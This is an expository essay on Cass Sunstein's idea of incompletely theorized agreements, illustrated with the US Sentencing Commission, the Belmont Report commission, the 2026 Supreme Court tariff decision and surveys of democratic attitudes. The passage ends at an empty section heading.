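# Incompletely theorized agreements: agreeing on cases without agreeing on principles

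## What an incompletely theorized agreement is

An incompletely theorized agreement is one whose parties do not share all the reasoning that leads from a general theory to a particular outcome. They may want the same side to win a lawsuit but disagree about why, or endorse the same principle but disagree about what it requires. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named the idea in the 1990s, in work on how judges with incompatible views of justice decide cases together. Writers on bioethics, health policy and AI have since used it.

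In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, Sunstein (1994) took endangered species as an example. People who want the law to protect these species disagree about why. Some think that humans have obligations to species, or to nature as such. Others value the ecological stability that a species helps to maintain, and others hope that some obscure species will yield a medicine. Suppose, as an invented case, that a company asks to dam a river. The dam would wipe out a fish that lives nowhere else, that nobody has studied closely and that other animals in the river eat. All of these people would refuse permission.

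Their refusal is a verdict, a judgment on one case. They can probably also agree on a low-level principle that supports it, such as that the state should not license a project that would drive a species extinct. That principle is enough to decide the dam case, but it leaves open why extinction is bad. Only a general theory could answer that, and someone who believes that nature has value in itself would disagree about the answer with someone who thinks that only human welfare counts. A person's rationale is the set of reasons she gives for the verdict, however general they are. Rationales matter beyond the case at hand because they imply verdicts on other cases.

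### Sunstein's definition

In Sunstein's sense, people theorize a subject completely when they accept both a general theory and a series of steps connecting it to a concrete conclusion. He thinks people rarely do this, alone or in groups. An agreement is incompletely theorized if the parties share no general theory, or if they share one but don't agree on the steps from it to the conclusion.

In the lectures, Sunstein is most interested in agreements among participants in legal disputes, who "agree on the result and a narrow or low-level explanation for it" and need not agree on fundamental principle. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, in effect adds a procedure. Participants offer no larger or more abstract explanation than the case needs, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In the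 lectures, they may also move toward more ambitious theory, but only when they cannot decide the case without it.

People can reach an incompletely theorized agreement without openly disagreeing about theory. Some participants have no general theory, believe they have none, or find theoretical disputes annoying. A judge who is sure of the result but unsure what justifies it can join the agreement on the same terms as a convinced Kantian.

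### Agreement on principles, on rules and on outcomes

People often agree on a general principle without agreeing on what it entails. People who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion, and supporters of racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Sunstein also calls such agreements incompletely specified, because someone, often not a party to the agreement, still has to decide what they require. The drafters of Eastern Europe's new constitutions adopted many abstract provisions that later readers were bound to dispute. American legislators have told agencies to make regulation "feasible" or "reasonable", or to provide "a margin of safety", and have left officials to work out what those words mean in practice.

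People can agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the more general theory that justifies it and how it applies to particular cases. For example, two people might support the rule that the state may restrict speech only when the speech poses a clear and present danger. One may base the rule on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, and the other on the Kantian idea of respect for persons. They may also disagree about whether the rule lets the government stop a particular speech by members of the Ku Klux Klan, and two utilitarians could disagree about that as easily as a utilitarian and a Kantian.

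Sunstein's main subject, however, is agreement on outcomes and on the low-level rules or standards that account for them. By an outcome he means who wins and who loses. People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that it applies to a defendant called Jones, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. Courts reach such agreements mainly through low-level rules and analogies with earlier cases.

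Not all of Sunstein's illustrations fit that description. He imagines judges who agree that the Supreme Court should not overrule *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision recognizing a constitutional right to abortion (the Court did overrule it, in 2022). One judge thinks the Court should respect its own precedents. A second thinks *Roe* rightly protected women's equality, a third thinks it rightly protected privacy, and a fourth thinks abortion restrictions are unlikely to protect fetuses in practice. These judges agree on the outcome, but it is hard to find even a low-level explanation they share. The judge who relies only on precedent would have had the same reason to stand by a decision that went the other way. So Sunstein's term covers both joint opinions that give a narrow reason and votes that merely coincide. A judge deciding a later case will get much more help from a joint opinion.

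A recent survey found a similar pattern. Winiger, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care*, asked chaplains, theologians and other experts, nearly all of them in North America and Europe, how health-care chaplaincy should use AI. They ran a Delphi study, in which panelists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. In the second round, which 83 people completed, 86.8% of those who gave an opinion agreed that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals. Fewer, 70.8%, agreed with the matching objection that rituals and sacraments are invalid or inappropriate when an AI performs them, and the answers were too spread out to meet the study's definition of consensus. The gap was far wider on ethical and moral decision-making, where 96.3% endorsed a limit on AI's role and 40.8% endorsed the theological claim that such decisions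 should rest with religious authorities.

Winiger and colleagues suggest that this may be an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense. The reading is plausible, but each of those comparisons tests only one candidate reason. The panel did converge on another objection, with 86.3% accepting that replacing embodied human presence with AI undermines the sacred dimension of care. Most panelists may well share this low-level reason for keeping AI away from rituals, in which case they agree on more than the verdict.

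### Verdicts without reasons

Judges almost always give reasons for their decisions, but a common-law jury normally announces only its verdict. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much jurors must agree on to reach one. Arizona treated first-degree murder as a single crime that a prosecutor could prove in either of two ways, as a premeditated killing or as a killing in the course of a felony such as robbery. The jurors who convicted Edward Schad did not have to agree on which it was. Justice David Souter, writing for himself and three colleagues, found nothing unconstitutional in that. He wrote that the Court had never suggested that jurors must agree on a single means by which the defendant committed the crime, and that in litigation generally, different pieces of evidence may persuade different jurors "even when they agree upon the bottom line".

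An unexplained jury verdict is the limiting case of incomplete theorization, and an odd one. Jurors can disagree about which witness to believe, or about whether a killer planned the act, without disagreeing about moral theory. Nobody outside the jury room can tell from the verdict whether all twelve jurors had the same rationale or no two did.

### Why "high" and "low" are comparative terms

Sunstein uses "high", "low" and "abstract" as relative terms, like "big" and "old", which make sense only in comparison with something else. A ban on sex discrimination, for example, is less abstract than a Kantian theory of equality but more abstract than a ruling that one employer's height requirement breaks the law. Sunstein admits that he has no algorithm for telling a high-level theory from an intermediate one.

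He roughly describes low-level principles as justifications that nobody presents as derived from a particular large theory of the right or the good, that have an ambiguous relation to such theories, and that are compatible with one or more of them. "One or more" is too loose for his purpose. A principle compatible only with utilitarianism will not bring a Kantian into the agreement, so a useful low-level principle has to fit at least the theories that the parties hold.

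Because the levels are relative, other researchers can draw them to suit their own problem. Baker, Mason and colleagues (2021) did this in *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* for a dispute about expensive drugs that slightly extend the lives of terminally ill people. Their top level consists of principles, such as getting the most health from a fixed budget or giving priority to the worst off. The middle level consists of policies, such as a cost-effectiveness threshold or a separate fund for cancer drugs. The bottom level consists of choices between groups of patients when the budget will not cover everyone. They propose questioning the same people at all three levels, because consensus might appear at any of them. They illustrate the method with invented response patterns, so the paper does not show where the public actually agrees.

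In discussing end-of-life disputes between clinicians and patients' families, *Incompletely Theorized Agreement and Accommodated Disagreement in the Surrogate Wars* quotes a definition from the health-policy scholar Jennifer Prah Ruger that fits this flexible use well. She describes such an agreement as "not uniformly theorized at all levels", where the levels run from broad justifications down to the details of a single case. Her definition covers a family and a doctor who share principles but disagree about one patient, as well as those who agree about the patient but not about principles.

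### Overlapping consensus and Mill's intermediate principles

Incompletely theorized agreements resemble John Rawls's "overlapping consensus." According to Rawls's *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989), people with different comprehensive moral views may still agree on a political conception of justice, and this agreement lets a constitutional regime keep widespread allegiance. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which recommends incompletely theorized agreements to rival camps in AI policy, treats the two ideas as broadly similar.

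Sunstein accepts that incompletely theorized agreements and Rawls's overlapping consensus are related, since both are ways of seeking stability among people with different comprehensive views, but insists that they are "far from the same". He is interested in people who disagree on general principles but can agree on individual cases. Rawls, he says, is more interested in people who disagree on particulars but agree on abstractions, and who use that agreement for political purposes. This contrast is a little too simple, because Rawls's citizens also disagree about something more general than the conception of justice they share, namely the religious or philosophical doctrines from which each of them reaches it. In Sunstein's terms, they look rather like people who share a mid-level principle, though a very abstract one.

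The larger difference is in what each writer thinks people can agree on. One liberal hope is that citizens who disagree about the good life can still unite around abstract principles of right. Sunstein doubts this because citizens of actual democracies disagree about the right as well as the good, and many of them distrust abstractions altogether. His account also concerns a narrower group, since it describes how judges should reason in public. He grants that high-level theories have a proper and large role in democratic politics.

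The idea that people agree more easily at lower levels of abstraction is much older than either writer. Sunstein opens the lectures with a passage from John Stuart Mill's essay on Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, in which Mill says that people "are more easily brought to agree in their intermediate principles" than in their first ones. Mill was a utilitarian himself and never doubted that there was a first principle. But he thought happiness was too complex and indefinite to pursue except through secondary ends, and that people with different ultimate standards often agree on those ends. When two secondary principles conflict, he wrote in the same essay, a direct appeal to some first principle becomes necessary.

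### From one case to the next

People who agree on a case may share a concept or only a verdict, so it is unclear what their agreement implies about the next case. In practice, lawyers infer a good deal from it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies legal theory to how AI systems might serve people with conflicting values, describes incompletely theorized agreements as the "fixed points" from which analogical reasoning can bring new cases within the law. The endangered fish example shows why this is less simple than it sounds. The table compares the dam with two more invented cases and shows whether a given rationale, taken alone, gives a reason for protection in each.

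| Case | Obligation to species | Ecological stability | Possible medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dam would wipe out an unstudied fish on which other river animals feed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A zoo's closure would end a species that survives only there and that scientists have studied exhaustively | Yes | No | No |
| Draining a lake would ruin the local food web by killing its fish, a well-studied species that thrives elsewhere | No | Yes | No |

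An observer could not tell from the verdict on the dam that its supporters will split over the zoo. The low-level principle is of limited help. It forbids the state to license the zoo's closure, but people who accepted it for the sake of ecology or medicine must then choose between the principle and their reasons for accepting it. The principle has no bearing on the lake, because no species is about to die out.

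These people may have more in common than a vote. *Re-engineering contested concepts* examines a similar problem among philosophers who defend rival theories of a disputed concept. It places the problem within reflective equilibrium, a method in which a thinker adjusts principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The paper argues that the rivals need not be talking past each other if they began with enough of the same commitments. But each then revises those commitments in a different direction, so a shared starting point is "no guarantee for shared concepts" at the end.

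## How people with different principles reach the same verdict

Sunstein considers rules and analogies the two main routes to an incompletely theorized agreement. Either can produce a shared verdict, but neither guarantees a good one. Two American commissions and a recent Supreme Court decision show how far such agreement can go and who has to deal with what it leaves unsettled.

### Agreement through rules

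Sunstein describes three ways in which reliance on rules can be incompletely theorized. People may agree that a rule binds them without a theory of why. They may agree on what the rule means but on very little else. Or they may agree that it is a good rule, but for different reasons.

Social security benefits for disabled people depend on a detailed definition of disability. Suppose three officials apply it. The first regards the benefits as insurance that workers have paid for, and the second thinks a decent society supports anyone who cannot earn a living. Both approve of the rule. The third thinks the whole scheme is a mistake but accepts that officials must apply the laws the legislature passes. All three will find the same applicant eligible, although they agree only on what the definition means and that it binds them.

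Agreement about what a rule means is no evidence that the rule is wise. Sunstein imagines a law that forbids anyone under twenty to work. Everyone would understand it, but he thinks it would be neither just nor efficient. Rules also don't cover every case. If an applicant has a condition that nobody considered when drafting the definition, the three officials need another way to decide, and they will probably look for a similar applicant whose case they have already settled.

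### Analogy in five steps

In a legal analogy, people reason from a settled case (the source) to an unsettled one (the target). Sunstein breaks the process into five steps. In his example, the law already protects an employee fired for agreeing to serve on a jury, and the open question is whether it also protects one fired for refusing to commit perjury.

1. The source case has certain features. The employee did what the law asked of her, and her employer dismissed her for it.
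2. The target case shares some of those features and adds others. This employee also lost her job for obeying the law, but the law forbade her to do something, where it had called on the juror to act.
3. The law treats the source case in a particular way: the employer may not fire the juror.
4. Some low-level principle explains that treatment. Sunstein's suggestion is that an employer cannot require an employee to commit a crime.
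5. The same principle covers the target case, so the employer may not fire the employee who refused to lie under oath.

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. Any two cases differ somehow, so lawyers have to argue that a difference is irrelevant. They mean either that precedent has ruled it out as a ground for distinguishing the cases or that nobody can turn it into a distinction of principle. A judge therefore needs some principle in mind to decide even the first case, which is why Sunstein finds it a little misleading to say, as the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes did, that a common-law court "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Sunstein's critics think a judge needs much more theory than he admits.

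Legal analogies also differ from everyday ones. Someone whose German shepherd is gentle with children may expect the next one to be gentle too, and he may turn out to be wrong. The lawyer who compares the juror with the reluctant perjurer is making a claim about how a court ought to treat the second employee, not a prediction, so no later observation will test it. The main check on her is whether other lawyers accept the comparison.

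An economist who wants employers to be free to dismiss almost anyone can agree that an employer may not fire a worker for refusing to commit a crime. A socialist who thinks that workers own their jobs can agree too. Neither has to say when other dismissals are fair. Sunstein adds that settled cases give judges shared premises for starting an argument. But a judge may cite settled cases that support a conclusion her colleagues did not expect, and the judges may still disagree in the end.

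People can also complete all five steps with different principles in mind. Someone might explain the juror's protection by saying that employers may not use the threat of dismissal to interfere with the courts. Like Sunstein's principle, this one covers the perjury case. But if an employer fires a worker for refusing to dump toxic waste illegally, Sunstein's principle protects her and the one about courts doesn't apply. The principle about courts would protect a worker fired for volunteering to testify when no law required it, but Sunstein's would not. Unless a case like these came up, two lawyers who agreed about the juror and perjury cases might never discover that they had different principles in mind.

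### The Sentencing Commission and past practice

Sunstein's main example of agreement through a rule is the United States Sentencing Commission. Congress created it in 1984 because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. A study of one federal circuit had found that sentences for identical cases could range from three to twenty years in prison. The commission's seven members, three of them federal judges, had to write guidelines that covered 688 criminal statutes.

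One of the seven commissioners was Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge and later a Supreme Court justice. Breyer (1988) explained in *The Federal Sentencing Guidelines and the Key Compromises upon Which They Rest* why the commissioners did not derive the sentences from a theory of punishment. Some experts had urged them to follow "just deserts" by ranking crimes by seriousness and setting punishments in the same order. But the commissioners disagreed about the ranking, and Breyer thought that a group in this position tends to trade. One commissioner gets his way on environmental crimes, which he considers especially grave, a second on the crimes he finds repugnant, and a third on his own concerns. As a result, punishments rise in every area.

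Breyer cited draft guidelines from the District of Columbia as an example of what group ranking can produce. A commission there had rated incest, except between consenting adults, as more serious than assault with a dangerous weapon and as serious as arson or violent robbery. His objection was therefore partly about procedure. Even if each commissioner had a coherent view of what criminals deserve, the list they reached by bargaining might not have matched anyone's view.

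Other experts wanted the commission to choose sentences based on their effect on crime. According to theories of deterrence, very long sentences might not be worth their extra cost, and a short confinement might deter white-collar criminals better than long probation. But the commission had to choose between, say, forty months and fifty for hundreds of offenses, and nobody had data linking such small differences in punishment to differences in crime.

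So the commissioners took past sentences as their baseline. They analyzed 10,000 cases to find which facts had affected punishment, and set most new sentences close to the old averages. Breyer gave the example of an armed bank robber. Robbery starts at level 18 on the guidelines' scale of seriousness, the sum he took adds two levels, and the gun adds three. For an offender with one serious earlier conviction, level 23 means 51 to 63 months in prison. Breyer wrote that if the commission had done its job, most observers should recognize this as roughly what such a robber would have served before.

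A commissioner who believed in desert could accept that number as the accumulated judgment of many judges about what robbers deserve. One who believed in deterrence could accept it because he had no evidence for a better number. The members disagreed about what punishment is for, but the procedure did not require them to settle that question.

However, Congress had strongly hinted that the commission should look at past practice. Breyer mentions in a footnote that the statute required it to find out, "as a starting point", how long prisoners actually served, although it did not bind the commission to those averages. Because the seven members did not find past practice as neutral ground entirely by themselves, the episode is weaker evidence than Sunstein's retelling suggests of how rival theorists converge when left alone.

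The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2001) gave a different reason in its guidelines manual, writing that it didn't need to choose between desert and crime control because in most cases either philosophy leads to the same or similar sentences. This is hard to reconcile with Breyer's account, because if nobody could derive detailed sentences from either theory, nobody could check that the two sets of sentences matched. The claim is more believable for coarse comparisons, since both theories recommend punishing murder more than theft. Even then there are exceptions, as the commissioners recognized in the drafting principles they adopted in December 1986. They noted that tax evasion, which is hard to detect, might call for a heavier sentence to deter it than the offense would otherwise merit.

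The commissioners found agreement harder when they departed from past sentencing practice. Judges had often given white-collar offenders probation, and the commission decided to require short periods of confinement instead. Some members also wanted to count a defendant's past arrests against him, while others wanted to give him credit for his age, work history or family ties. On questions like these, the members compromised or borrowed someone else's established practice, as when they modeled their criminal history rules on the federal Parole Commission's. Breyer reports that the departures from past practice made up a fairly small part of the guidelines but caused considerable controversy.

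Following precedent also repeats its errors. Sunstein concedes that past sentences may have reflected ignorance, confusion or prejudice, and the commission had found evidence that Black bank robbers convicted in the South were likely to serve about thirteen months longer than similar offenders. A common sentencing range should narrow the gap between two people who commit the same crime, but it doesn't help if judges had always punished that crime too harshly, because the average sentence is then too harsh as well.

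The commissioners left most of the questions they hadn't settled to judges. The commission asked judges to treat each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases. A judge who met an unusual case could depart from the guideline if she gave reasons, and an appeals court could then review whether the sentence was reasonable. Suppose a robber returns all the money before anyone notices the theft. A judge can't decide how much that matters without some view about whether she is punishing wickedness or preventing robberies, the question the commissioners had avoided. The commissioners also left plea bargaining largely unchanged, and planned to revise the guidelines after studying judges' reasons for accepting plea agreements.

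In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory for a different reason. Their mandatory use raised constitutional concerns, notably about the right to a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work* explains. Breyer himself wrote the opinion that created the advisory system, as Taylor points out in *How to End Interbranch Warfare On Criminal Sentencing*. The decision gave individual judges more room to act on their own views about desert and deterrence, though the justices were not reopening that dispute.

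### The National Commission and the Belmont Report

The best-known example of agreement through cases is another American body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress set it up in 1974, after well-publicized abuses of research subjects and a dispute about experiments on human fetuses, to say when researchers could ethically experiment on people, including vulnerable groups such as prisoners and young children. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the rest were lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. One skeptic reportedly joked that the country would now see "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

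The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on the commission's staff, recalled in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that the members never divided into scientists and non-scientists, and that they came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, including quite detailed ones. They managed this as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer classes. Suppose, to invent an example, that a researcher wants to draw a little blood from healthy five-year-olds. The members could compare this with the blood test in an ordinary checkup, which nobody objects to, and with a dangerous operation that would do the child no good, which almost everybody would forbid. They could then discuss which of the two the proposal resembles more, and in what respects.

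The commissioners disagreed when they asked themselves which principles justified their conclusions. Catholics cited Catholic principles and humanists cited humanist ones. Toulmin wrote that the commissioners knew what they agreed about, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

Because the commissioners were surer of their shared judgments than of the principles that supposedly supported them, Toulmin doubted that the principles supported anything. He came to think that each member appealed to principles mainly to reconcile the group's conclusions with his or her other religious or philosophical commitments. His observations are not enough to establish this, since a person can be more confident of a judgment than of any principle behind it and still have reached the judgment partly because of the principle. For example, a Catholic member may have noticed certain features of a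 case because Catholic teaching had trained her to look for them.

Other evidence from inside the commission is mixed. Albert Jonsen, one of the eleven members, endorsed the same account in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), a defense of case-based ethics, but he wrote it with Toulmin, so his support is not independent. Another member, the law professor David Louisell, dissented in part from the commission's 1975 report on fetal research because he thought some of the research it allowed would sacrifice innocent human life to a supposed social need. Comparing cases had evidently not kept his deepest commitments out of the discussion. Toulmin claimed only that the members nearly always came close to agreement, which is compatible with one partial dissent, though this one came on the subject where a dispute about fundamentals was most likely.

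A larger difficulty is that the commission's Belmont Report sets out three general moral principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Congress had asked the commission to identify such principles, and the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, say the commission's recommendations rested on them. If eleven people signed a statement of the principles behind their recommendations, it seems wrong to say that they could not agree on the reasons for them.

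The two accounts are compatible if they concern different levels. Respect for persons is more abstract than a rule about blood samples from children, but a Catholic and a secular humanist can both accept it, the Catholic because God made human beings in his image and the humanist because people can direct their own lives. The members therefore seem to have agreed on cases and mid-level principles but disagreed about the deeper principles that justify them, such as the Catholic and humanist principles in Toulmin's story. The National Academies read his story similarly, as one about people with different moral and religious premises who reach the same conclusion, and call this a type of overlapping consensus.

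It is less clear whether the cases or the principles came first. In Toulmin's account, the members began arguing about principles only after they had settled the cases. But according to the Belmont Report, it grew out of a four-day meeting in February 1976 and monthly discussions over nearly four years. The commission was still working on its recommendations about prisoners and children when it held that meeting. The members may well have used judgments about cases to work out what the principles meant, and the principles to organize the cases. Toulmin was probably right that nobody deduced the recommendations from a theory, but the existence of the Belmont Report makes it hard to believe that general principles played no part.

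The Belmont Report acknowledges that those principles left hard cases open. Respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners volunteer for research, but also protecting them, because prison life may pressure them into volunteering. The commissioners called this a dilemma. They had issued recommendations about prisoners, but a principle that supports both sides could not settle every new study. Judging those studies fell largely to institutional review boards, the committees that examine proposed research on human subjects, which were central to the commission's recommendations. When the commission's detailed advice and three principles are not enough, board members have to do what the commissioners did and compare the new study with ones they are sure about.

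### Where the justices stopped agreeing about tariffs

Appeals court judges publish their reasons and record which parts of an opinion each of them joins, so a reader can often see exactly where their agreement ends. That point is easy to find in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the President economic powers in a declared emergency over a foreign threat, including the power to "regulate … importation". In 2025 President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and higher duties on particular countries. The total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the act does not authorize the President to impose tariffs.

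Their ruling was broader than the one they reviewed. The appeals court had rejected these particular tariffs, which it called unbounded in scope, amount and duration. Only four of its judges said that the act authorized no tariffs at all, but all six justices in the Supreme Court majority reached that conclusion.

The six justices also shared many reasons for their verdict. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The act lists nine things the President may do to imports and mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate securities trading but cannot tax it. The act also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids anyone to tax, so part of the act would be unconstitutional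 if "regulate" included taxing. Because all six justices joined this reasoning, the case is not a plurality decision on its central holding.

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an executive official who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on this. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary methods of reading statutes gave the same result. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains that the parts of Roberts's opinion that only three justices supported are not binding precedent. Those parts include the conclusion, where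 Roberts writes "we hold that IEEPA does not authorize the President to impose tariffs". Six justices did support an earlier passage, in which Roberts writes that the power to regulate importation does not include the power to impose tariffs.

The table sets out how many of the six accepted each step.

| Claim | Who accepted it |
|---|---|
| The act authorizes no tariffs | All six |
| In this act, the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them | All six |
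| The reports that congressional committees wrote on the act and its predecessor also support this reading | Jackson, writing alone |
| The President needed clear authorization under the major questions doctrine | Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett |
| The doctrine is a special rule that protects Congress's constitutional power to make law | Gorsuch, in a separate opinion |
| The doctrine is part of a commonsense reading of what Congress wrote | Barrett, in a separate opinion |

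Even the three justices who relied on the doctrine disagreed about what it is. Barrett had earlier explained her view with an example about a babysitter. A parent hands the sitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun, and the sitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thinks it is common sense that the sitter has gone beyond her instructions. Gorsuch agrees that she has, but for a different reason. He thinks the parent's words cover the trip, since rollercoasters are fun, but the sitter is at fault because she is acting on someone else's authority, and people who do that need clear permission for anything extraordinary. If one parent had said the same words to the other, the trip might have been fine. Roberts appeals to both "common sense" and the separation of powers in his opinion, so Gorsuch and Barrett could both sign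 it without settling their argument.

Gorsuch also questioned whether Kagan's group had really done without the major questions doctrine. Kagan's group had pointed out that no earlier president had used the act to impose tariffs, that the power the President claimed was enormous, and that Congress does not usually delegate in this way. Gorsuch argued that these are all considerations from the doctrine under another name. He added that justices in this group had read equally broad language generously in earlier cases. He is right that the two camps weigh many of the same facts, but Kagan uses them to help show what the words mean, while Gorsuch treats them as a reason to demand clear words from Congress even when the ordinary meaning of a statute favors the President.

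That difference had already changed some votes. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the government relied on a statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs in an emergency. The Court refused to read this as a power to cancel $430 billion of student debt. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson dissented because they thought the words were broad enough to allow it.

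The size of a tariff matters under the major questions doctrine but hardly at all under the rationale that the power to regulate does not include the power to tax. If a president used the same act to put a 1% tariff on imported umbrellas for a month, that tariff would be as unlawful under the taxation rationale as one of 145%. The major questions doctrine would give much less reason to object, because nothing about the umbrella tariff is extraordinary. Six justices accepted the reasoning about taxation, so lower courts would know that even the small tariff is unlawful. They have less guidance for a case in which a president claims some vast power other than taxation under the vague words of another emergency statute. The shared reasoning about the word "regulate" may not apply to such a case, and the justices who agreed about tariffs could easily split again.

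The majority deliberately left later courts to decide how far the President's power to regulate imports extends and whether he could have imposed similar tariffs under other statutes. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett said that the major questions doctrine applies to emergency powers and to tariffs despite their effect on foreign affairs, but they were two votes short of a majority.

They might have found those votes among the dissenters if the only question had been whether the doctrine is sound. In a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined, Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended the doctrine and agreed that major executive actions normally need clear authorization. He thought the act supplied it, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs in any case. Six justices therefore accepted the major questions doctrine in some form, but they split three to three over the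 tariffs.

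## Agreement on principles with disagreement on cases

The six justices who accepted the major questions doctrine then split over the tariffs. This is the reverse of what happened on the sentencing and research commissions, where members agreed on cases but not on principles. Sunstein considers it familiar for people to agree on a principle and disagree on cases, and notes that their agreement on the principle can be "comfortable and even emphatic".

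### How an abstract phrase wins support

People with different views can all support an abstract phrase because each of them can fill in the details without revealing them. Their disagreement comes out only when someone, often an outsider to the agreement, applies the phrase to a case.

Congress used the word "feasible", one of Sunstein's examples, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which told the Secretary of Labor to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Suppose, with invented figures, that new ventilation in textile mills would cost $500 million and prevent ten cases of lung disease a year, and that the industry could afford it. One legislator might think a measure is feasible if the mills can install it and stay in business, so the government must require the ventilation. Another might think a measure is not feasible if it costs far more than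 it is worth. Both can vote for the act and tell their constituents that they got what they wanted.

The textile industry argued for something like the second reading when the Labor Department limited cotton dust, which causes a lung disease. Legislators had agreed on the word "feasible" in 1970, but its meaning was still in dispute more than ten years later. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), five Supreme Court justices held that it means capable of being done, so the department did not have to weigh costs against benefits. Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He had written a year earlier that the feasibility requirement was a mirage, "assuming any form desired by the beholder", and that Congress had left officials a choice that the Constitution requires legislators to make. Even someone who rejects his view of the Constitution can accept his description of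 the requirement.

Legislators may also leave a phrase open for good reasons. Nobody in 1970 could have set the right limit for every substance in every factory. The drafters of a constitution know even less about which cases will arise, and they might never finish if they had to settle all of them first.

Sunstein gives the example of people who agree that the government may not discriminate by race but disagree about whether it may segregate prisons when racial tensions are severe. Someone who objects to any racial classification will object to segregated cells, but someone who objects only to treating one race as inferior may accept a short separation that prevents killings and applies to every prisoner alike. The Supreme Court faced this question in *Johnson v. California* (2005), which concerned California's policy of separating new prisoners by race for up to 60 days to reduce gang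 violence. The majority made the principle more precise by holding that courts must apply their strictest test to the policy, but it left a lower court to decide whether the policy passed.

### Democratic principles in two American cities

In the 1950s many political theorists thought that a democracy could not survive unless nearly all its citizens agreed on fundamental principles. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) tested whether Americans did agree by interviewing a random one percent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida.

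Their interviewers read out five general statements, including that democracy is the best form of government, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and that people in the minority should be free to seek majority support. Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%. The voters then gave their opinions on ten applications of these principles, and agreement did not reach 90% on any of them. On six, opinion in both cities was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Those six included whether only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum, whether someone may give a speech against churches and religion, and whether a Communist may run for mayor.

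The principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy implies that people who pay no taxes should be able to vote on tax-funded projects. Voters came fairly close to agreeing that they should not. Among the highly educated respondents, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would not have let them vote.

Prothro and Grigg had chosen voters who were likely to agree with one another. Both cities had universities, so the sample contained unusually many highly educated people, who gave the most democratic answers to every question. But the wording of the questions could exaggerate the gap between principles and applications. The democratic response to all five general statements was "agree", while for six of the ten applications it was "disagree", so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would have made the gap look larger than it was.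 The wording cannot explain the whole gap, because voters also divided over the speech against religion and a speech in favor of Communism, where "agree" was the democratic answer.

Prothro and Grigg present the gap between agreement on principles and disagreement on cases as a failure of logic, and they set out the taxpayer question as a syllogism to show this. But people rarely list the exceptions when they endorse a principle. A voter who says "every citizen" may mean every citizen with a stake in the decision. If so, he is consistent, but he and his neighbors agreed partly on the wording rather than the principle. Another voter may understand the principle exactly as his neighbors do but care more about something else. Prothro and Grigg inferred that respondents who would silence a Communist were expressing hostility to Communism, not to free speech. The percentages alone don't distinguish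 between these two kinds of voter.

The percentages also do not measure what people would do. In Tallahassee, 42.0% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned actively for mayor, and white residents had not tried to obstruct him.

Herbert McClosky's *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964) extended the comparison to a national sample of about 1,500 adults and about 3,000 delegates and alternates from the 1956 party conventions. About 89% of each group said they believed in free speech for all, whatever their views. But half of the general public and 18% of the delegates also agreed that a book with wrong political views does not deserve to be published. McClosky counted 75% agreement as a consensus. The lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* summarize his results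 as showing that both groups overwhelmingly supported the abstract principles, but only the politically active widely accepted the "rules of the game", such as fair procedure and respect for minorities.

In *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, the political theorist Joseph Femia (1979) later challenged the theory and evidence of both studies. The studies were controversial partly because others concluded from them that democracy could rest on an active elite and the apathy of everyone else. The finding that people agree more about democratic principles than about their applications does not depend on that conclusion.

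### Recent surveys of democracy and free speech

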